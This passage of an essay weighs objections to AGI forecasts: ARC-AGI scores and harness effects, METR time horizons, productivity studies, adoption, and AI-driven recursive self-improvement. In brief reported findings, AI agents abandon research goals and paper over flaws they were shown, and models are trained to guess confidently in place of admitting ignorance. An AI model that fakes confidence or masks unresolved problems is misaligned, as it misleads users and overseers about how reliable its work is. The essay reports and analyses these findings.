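Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, and the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said models resemble the first, because developers train them on every past problem and many invented variations. This would explain how a model can win programming contests and still, when asked to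 fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first while fixing the second.

Models train on far more data than people learn language from. Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, between 100,000 and a million times as many. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* estimates that a child takes in at most 105 million words by the age of four.

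Driving shows the same gap. A writer for Transformer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving test in Florida, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. The robotaxi company Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, over 100,000 times as far. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Waymo's cars drive to carry passengers, whether or not the software needs the practice.

One explanation for why people need less data than models is that evolution did most of their training in advance. Patel doubts this, because the human genome holds at most 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution may have produced a very good way of learning, but the genome is too small to store what the brain learns. Evolution also doesn't explain why a trained model still needs so much data to learn one more skill. An educated person can learn a new programming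 language without hundreds of teachers, while AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for a single skill.

Bigger models do learn more from each token, so scaling might close the gap by itself. The 2022 formula, with its separate penalties for limited size and limited data, suggests that it cannot. At the best split of compute, the size penalty is b/a times the data penalty, or 0.82 times with the 2022 exponents. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty at all, so its data penalty could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. That would reduce the data needed by a factor of

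(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

With the revised 2024 constants, the factor is about 7. Patel rounds it to 10, still far less than the gap of at least 100,000. The calculation is good evidence that making today's models larger will not make them learn as efficiently as people, but it applies only to the current training method, and a new one could follow a different curve.

Developers may not need that efficiency. A company trains a model once and uses it in billions of sessions, so training can be worthwhile even if it is extremely inefficient. In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, Charlie O'Neill accepts the figure but thinks it measures "the wrong loop". It compares a lifetime of human learning with pretraining, and he thinks people should look instead at how quickly the finished model learns new things. Chollet's tests were designed to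 measure something close to that.

### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet, a software engineer and co-founder of ARC Prize, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

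His tests therefore use puzzles that need little prior knowledge and that nobody should have seen before. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but often combines several rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, discover the goal and work out how to reach it.

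Models caught up on each test faster than on the one before. On ARC-AGI-1, the preview of o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024 at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle, and a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at about $12 per puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored about 3% in spring 2025, Grok 4 scored 16% in July and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54% in December. The leading models then started near zero again on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% by July 2026.

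That score puzzled OpenAI's researchers because GPT-5.6 Sol had finished much harder video games. They found that the harness, the software that connects a model to a test, was partly responsible. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its recent moves but not why it had made them. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

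ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long records, using features that the model's developer designed. The choice of harness made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's results in September 2026.

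| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra hardly needed extra reasoning in the harness that kept its memory intact. With no extra reasoning there, it scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort in the harness that didn't. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one by its publisher, The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in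 a few months.

The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the Provider Adapter is more sensible for testing whether a system can learn a new game, since a person who forgot the reasons for their moves would also play badly. Chollet's foundation still thinks an AGI should manage under the Standard conditions by deciding for itself what to write down.

The most important result for Chollet's objection is the number of moves. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and calculated the median number of moves for each level among those who finished it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that people would still need fewer moves than AI after AI could finish the games.

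This does not quite show that Astra learns as efficiently as a person. The test counts moves within a new game but not earlier practice, which should count under Chollet's own definition. A model that had trained on thousands of similar games would have gained part of its skill from that data. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize calls the result progress towards generalisation and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

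Chollet's objection is harder to refute than any one of his tests is to pass, because ARC Prize designs a new test whenever models master the old one. To settle it, he has suggested that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That criterion is fair, and models have mastered each new test sooner than the last.

### Reliability and symbols

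Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well only on cases that resemble their training examples. His 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* illustrates this with a network that learns to repeat binary numbers from examples that are all even, and so end in 0. A person would soon conclude that the output always matches the input, but the simple networks Marcus tested kept ending their answers in 0 even when the input was odd. He proposes combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules about variables, because the rule "output = x" holds for every x.

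In June 2025 Marcus found support in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, and found that the models solved small versions but failed completely on larger ones. Critics replied that the test required the models to write out every move. Ten discs take 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, moves, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish only 36% of attempts. Solutions to larger versions could also be too long for the models to output. Still, a program of a few lines solves the puzzle for any number of discs, which was Marcus's point about symbols, though the critics could answer that the models knew how to write that program.

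Invented facts are the kind of unreliability most users notice. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI blamed them partly on how developers score models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so training rewards guessing. If they are right, better scoring would help, even without a new kind of network. But the problem remains, as OpenAI's warning about its unchecked mathematical manuscripts shows.

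The recent successes support one half of Marcus's position, since symbols turned out to be very useful, and count against the other. The Riemann proof is trustworthy because Lean, a purely symbolic program, checked it. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra developed its own algebraic shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. In a separate test where ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, track moving patrols and check its predictions against what happened.

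But a model trained by standard methods wrote the symbols itself. Nobody had to build these rules into the network, which Marcus had thought would be necessary. No experiment will decide whether the combination of an LLM and a symbolic checker is a hybrid system, as Marcus could call it, or an LLM with a tool, as a scale maximalist could.

His more specific forecasts are easier to judge. In March 2022 he published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and progress since then has plainly contradicted the title. In May 2022 he listed five things that he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and converting any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI now looks likely to manage the proof conversion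 by then, but much less likely to manage the cooking.

### Learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), Patel based his objection on over 100 hours spent building LLM tools for his podcast, for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the results five out of ten. The main problem was that the models did not improve. A human editor notices small mistakes and learns what the audience likes, but a model's parameters stay fixed after training, and it does not carry what it picks up in one session into the next.

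Users can only improve the model's written instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing notes for the next student, who has never touched the instrument and couldn't learn to play from any set of notes. He predicted that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, fewer than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that one could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

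Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that reinforcement learning could in principle work much like human learning, since people also notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He added that a human lifetime of thinking takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, while training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as much. With that much compute, he argued, a model that learned as efficiently as a person would be vastly superhuman.

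Some at Anthropic were more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might not be as difficult as it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In late November 2026, Patel still described basic learning abilities as missing, so Douglas's prediction looks likely to fail.

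Longer sessions might solve the problem. If six months of work could fit into a model's context window, the text it can consider at one time, it would not need to change its parameters. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* explains why this takes so much memory. Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. Its parameters store only 0.075 bits for each token of its training text, about 35 million times less. An hour of video is about a million tokens and would take up 320 gigabytes. Newer designs store less per token, but Patel thinks that lasting skill requires compressing experience into the parameters, as people seem to do.

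One candidate method is on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, a model has context that a fresh copy lacks. Developers train the fresh copy to make the same predictions as the experienced one, so that what the model learned in the session passes into the copy's parameters. This requires no outside grader. A more speculative idea, which Patel calls dreaming, is for the model to build a simulation of its job and practise there. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, did something similar with Atari games, which are much easier to simulate than an office. It could beat novice humans after two hours of play on an unfamiliar game because it simulated dozens of games for every step it took in the real one.

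### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. On 13 November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He now expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics did most to persuade Patel. In about three years, models had gone from unreliable addition to the Navier–Stokes result without learning to ask deep new questions. He thinks AI research suits them even better. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, but an AI company mostly wants methods that measurably work, and a model can find those by combining known ideas and testing them persistently. He also cites METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded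 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

METR estimates that share at about 80%, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter post by an OpenAI employee, reports that sceptics objected that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public report and that its spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that the finding should not have surprised anyone who had followed what the companies were saying.

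Patel has not withdrawn his original objection. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that GPT-6 is still a "narrow intelligence" that can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot be his video editor. In 2025 he expected human researchers to need about seven years to work out continual learning, but he now expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, had made nearly the same argument in reply to the 2025 essay. He agreed that continual learning was missing, but he expected it by the end of 2028 because AI would by then be doing much of the research.

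### How the objections have fared

The table separates forecasts that have proved wrong, claims that still hold, and claims that no evidence could settle as stated.

| Critic | Contradicted | Still holds | Hard or impossible to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Text would never teach a model that objects move with a table; long answers would almost always go wrong | AI learns physical tasks slowly | Whether a model that answers correctly "really" understands the world |
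| Sutton and Sutskever | Nothing specific so far | Training takes at least 100,000 times more text than a person needs | Sutton's forecast that learning from experience will win, which has no date |
| Chollet | His foundation expected people to stay ahead in the number of moves needed | No ARC test covers open-ended goals | Whether skill in a new game reflects intelligence, when nobody knows how much practice came before |
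| Marcus | Deep learning was hitting a wall in 2022 | Models make errors that need an outside check | Whether an LLM with symbolic tools counts as a hybrid |
| Patel | Nothing yet, since his bets run to 2028 and 2032 | Models do not learn a job as an employee does | |

Most of the failed forecasts were predictions that models would never do some particular thing. The claims that still hold are about how models learn, and better test results have done little to weaken them. The strongest technical objections are therefore that training is inefficient and that models don't learn on the job.

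### Being general and building something general

Even these objections support a narrower conclusion than critics often draw. They are reasons to think that LLMs will not themselves be a general intelligence, but they do not rule out LLMs helping to build one. Software that lays out computer chips has no general intelligence, but nobody could design a modern chip without it. Patel now thinks that LLMs will not be a general intelligence but will help to build one.

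If LLMs can do most of the work of inventing a better learner, a missing ability delays AGI only until AI-assisted research finds a way to provide it. Even if LeCun is right that future AI will be built on world models, LLMs could still write the code and run the experiments that make world models work. A technical objection is therefore reassuring about timing only if AI research itself requires the missing ability.

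Current methods may not produce the judgment that research requires. Much of research consists of deciding which questions are worth asking and recognising a promising result before the data are conclusive, and people develop these skills over years on the job. Patel discusses a related objection from Cindy Wu, who wrote that most of the difficulty in building AGI lies in turning vague concepts into measures that a system cannot game. He answers that good measures already exist, such as loss on held-out text or how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen.

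Astra's results point to a problem with the second of those measures. On ARC-AGI-3 the model already masters unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, yet Patel says it still cannot learn to edit his videos. An automated AI researcher that optimised for new games could therefore score very well without finding the ability he thinks is missing. Loss on held-out text has a similar weakness, because it barely changed between 2023 and 2025 while OpenAI's models improved greatly. Patel's forecast depends on measures that track learning on the job more closely than either of these, and it is not yet clear that anyone has them.

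## Whether test results carry over to real work

Step 3 of the argument from scaling to risk assumes that systems with better test scores can do real work. This needs separate evidence, since a model can master mathematics and unfamiliar games and still be unable to edit Patel's videos, as he complains. The best-known attempt to connect tests with work is METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete.

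### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the four-step method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

1. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times.
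2. A model attempts each task several times, and software scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

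A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. A set of 1,000 one-hour problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because it splits easily into separate pieces. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

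*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to February 2026. METR added one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May.

| Model | Release or test | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
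| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 240-fold in about three years, or one doubling every four and a half months. Other estimates depend on the starting date. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling every seven months since 2019 and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. After enlarging its set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated about four months.

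These differences greatly affect forecasts. Going from 16 hours to a month's work, about 160 hours, takes 3.3 doublings. That is 10 months at the fastest of these rates, 13 months at a doubling every four months, and almost two years at a doubling every seven months.

### Why the longest estimates are unreliable

METR needs both tasks that a model solves and tasks that it fails to estimate the model's time horizon. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake that had raised the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

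The apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore be partly noise. But even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above the estimate for GPT-5 six months earlier, so the noise doesn't cast doubt on the growth itself.

METR's tasks also differ from most work. The people METR times are skilled and average about five years of relevant experience, but they start each task without background knowledge. METR compares them with new hires or freelancers, and thinks an employee who knew the project would often be faster. Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people was small and biased. He also lists differences that METR acknowledges: software can score every task, the model never has to deal with other agents, and few tasks involve scarce resources or penalize mistakes.

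In METR's tests, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less detailed data from other areas, including self-driving and ordinary computer use. Time horizons there also grew exponentially, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single figure can measure how much of the economy a model could automate.

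### From half right to nearly always right

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thinks a 50% success threshold is too low to learn anything about reliability from. An AI that succeeds half the time can still be useful if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, but they first let an AI try it and check the result. If the check takes one hour, the person spends five hours on average (1 + 0.5 × 8) and saves three. If the check takes five hours, the average is nine hours, which is longer than doing the task alone. For work that is hard to check, higher success thresholds are more informative.

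Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate them in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, and that any failure is final. This is LeCun's argument about accumulating errors with minutes in place of tokens. The chance of success is then

P = 2^(−t/h),

so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of all two-day tasks. The horizon for any success rate p is ln(p) / ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. This gives 0.322 for a success rate of 80% and about 0.0145, or roughly 1/70, for 99%.

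From Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 16 hours, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was about three hours, although Naam, whose critique comes below, reads it as four. Since 16 hours is a minimum, the true gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may be wider.

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve,

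P = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. The table compares both versions with three measurements, one from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

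| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant failure rate | 80% horizon, k = 0.6 | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 44 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | at least 5.2 hours | at least 2.4 hours | about 3 hours |

Ord's first model is too optimistic in all three cases. His second is closer for the two newer AI models but still too high for Opus 4.5, a result that puzzled Ord as well.

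The failure rate can fall during a task even if agents don't get better as they work. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, agents fail those early, and the attempts that survive are mostly at easier tasks. People have a lower k, about 0.37, so their success rate drops more slowly as tasks get longer than their 50% horizon. At four times that horizon, an agent with k = 0.6 would succeed 20% of the time, and a person with the same 50% horizon would succeed 31% of the time. This could mean that people are better at recovering from mistakes, but METR's human results combine people of different abilities, which would also lower k.

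Much practical work requires 99% reliability, but nobody knows how long a task AI models can complete that reliably (their 99% horizon). Hamilton's curve puts it at about 50 seconds for Mythos Preview. METR's curve typically gives a horizon about 20 times as long, and Ord notes that the data are not enough to tell which curve is right. METR says that measuring the horizon directly would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

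### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR's horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He estimated that METR's method would give horizons of about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The 2025 forecast *AI 2027* was further off, by a factor of more than 100.

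For *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to review tasks that researchers had given to coding agents, estimate how long each would take a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

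The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own. These rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, between March and October. The last two rows below use these rates for a rough check on Naam. They come from fitting the type of curve METR uses, with each rate placed at the geometric mean of its range's endpoints (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

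| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The last row matches Naam's figure, though partly by luck, because he had raised OpenAI's result to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. It also fits his claim that the 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than forecasters expected. But the implied 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is close to METR's trend. Each month's curve is fitted to only two data points, and the 80% horizon lies well outside their range, so the 50% row is more reliable.

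Google published less, and Naam's figure of nine minutes comes from a chart that appeared with the release of Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers a single period, so it cannot show a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) supports his general picture. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says people remain involved in the parts AI is starting to automate.

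One reply to Naam is that his comparison uses two different measures of task length. METR measures how long a task takes a capable newcomer, while OpenAI's classifier estimates how long it would take a person, presumably one who knows the work. Naam reports that METR's times could be as much as ten times those of an expert in the field. A tenfold difference would reduce his 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold.

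Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations. METR has not published horizons for the newest models, so he estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that a five-point gain doubles the 80% horizon. OpenAI's 16 minutes is 11 to 15 times shorter than the three or four hours measured for Mythos Preview, an older model.

The 80% threshold is very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with a task's length. If 15% of assignments are so unclear or broken that no agent could complete them, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall (0.80 / 0.85). On METR's curve with b = 1, that cuts the 80% horizon by three quarters. If 20% of assignments were impossible, no task would be short enough to give an 80% success rate. Naam adjusted for this, but the right adjustment is hard to know.

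The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. It understates progress if they hand over harder work as models improve, and overstates progress if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail. OpenAI warned that such changes may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

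These replies narrow the gap but don't close it. Naam is probably right that the METR chart, taken literally, greatly overstates the work that companies can safely leave to an agent. The data give weaker support to his claim that progress is much slower than the chart suggests, because that claim depends on using the 80% threshold.

The success rates behind OpenAI's averages also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The low scores for code are surprising because METR's time horizons are longest in software. They are probably low because production code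 must work with a large existing system, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained.

METR has also tried a measure without a pass mark, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or around $2,500 at $150 an hour. Each model could spend up to $10,000. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, but the pattern resembles its other results, in which agents are good value on small improvements and fall behind people as the work gets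 harder.

### What AI has done to developers' output

Studies of working programmers avoid the problem of choosing realistic tasks. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers supplied 246 tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

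The trial was small, and its developers knew their code unusually well, which is where AI helps least. Its more lasting lesson is that surveys of developers may be unreliable, since those in the trial misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. The true gain was therefore probably larger, and METR began redesigning the experiment.

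*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with about 1,400 similar projects that had not. Developers on the Cursor projects added several times as much code in the month after adoption, but the difference disappeared within about two months. Warnings from tools that scan code for likely faults rose by about 30%, and the code became about 40% more complex. Both increases lasted, and He and colleagues found that they contributed to the later slowdown. Projects that adopt Cursor may differ from others in ways that the matching missed, and the tools have improved since.

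Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap between writing code and finishing software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. This could happen if coding made up 36% of the work behind a release. Making coding 2.8 times as fast would then raise output by 30%, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. Even infinitely fast coding would raise output by only 56%.

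None of these studies tested the models of autumn 2026, so they don't show how much current systems help. They are better evidence that activity is a poor measure of output. A company can truthfully report that AI writes most of its code even if it hasn't become several times more productive. The limit on productivity could change, because AI might take over testing, review and planning too.

### Capability, reliability and adoption

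Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They base this on the gaps between capability, reliability and adoption. A test shows capability, which means a system can do something under good conditions. Reliability means it does so consistently enough for people to depend on it, and adoption means organisations have changed how they work to use it. Reliability can lag years behind capability, and adoption can lag years behind reliability.

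Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Electric motors did little for productivity for about 40 years, because owners first put them where steam engines had stood. The large gains came only after companies redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the pace at which people and organizations change to limit the spread of AI too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a sepsis-prediction algorithm installed in many US hospitals turned out to miss two thirds of cases. Such failures lead to safety rules, and developers often have to gain experience with a system on a small scale before people trust it with more, as happened with self-driving cars.

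Software needs no new factories and reaches millions of people at once, but Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish having access to AI from using it. One survey found that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Companies also need time to trust AI. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that even METR's record result for Mythos Preview would not by itself persuade companies to give AI control. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, which is hard to explain unless many customers are adopting AI quickly, at least for programming.

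A more serious reply is that AI laboratories can adopt new AI systems sooner than other institutions. They know the technology best, have it before the public does, and can change their procedures without a regulator's permission. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could grow very fast while hospitals and banks were still testing older models. Slow adoption elsewhere would then delay most of the economic benefits but not the arrival of dangerous systems.

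OpenAI's researchers have adopted coding agents very quickly. The median researcher's daily use, valued at the prices outside customers pay, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Infobae reports that in October agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher each calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. This adoption is far faster than the 40 years that factories needed, but these figures measure researchers' use of the tools rather than their discoveries.

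Narayanan and Kapoor accept that parts of AI research are being automated, but doubt that current agents have the judgment for the rest. With colleagues at Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute, they tested this in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days, computing power and thousands of dollars to spend on AI models. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

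The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor or artificial data. Within a day they had given up their most ambitious aims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When their own AI reviewers found serious problems, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying a different approach. This evidence is limited because there were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own methods. Still, the agents failed in judgment and persistence, which no automatically scored task would have revealed. A laboratory cannot fix these failures by adopting AI faster.

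## Whether AI can speed up its own development

The agents that abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day were working alone. In AI laboratories, most such systems work as assistants, and they could speed up development even without good judgment if the people directing them supply it. This speed-up is step 4 of the argument, and it matters because models that are not generally intelligent might still help to find whatever current methods lack.

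People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for claims of very different strength. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human intervention. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds researchers or chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which abilities grow without limit in a finite time.

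Cunningham and colleagues explain that even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow down if each improvement made the next one much harder to find. An intelligence explosion is therefore not certain, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be one if a machine could design better machines.

### A model of the feedback

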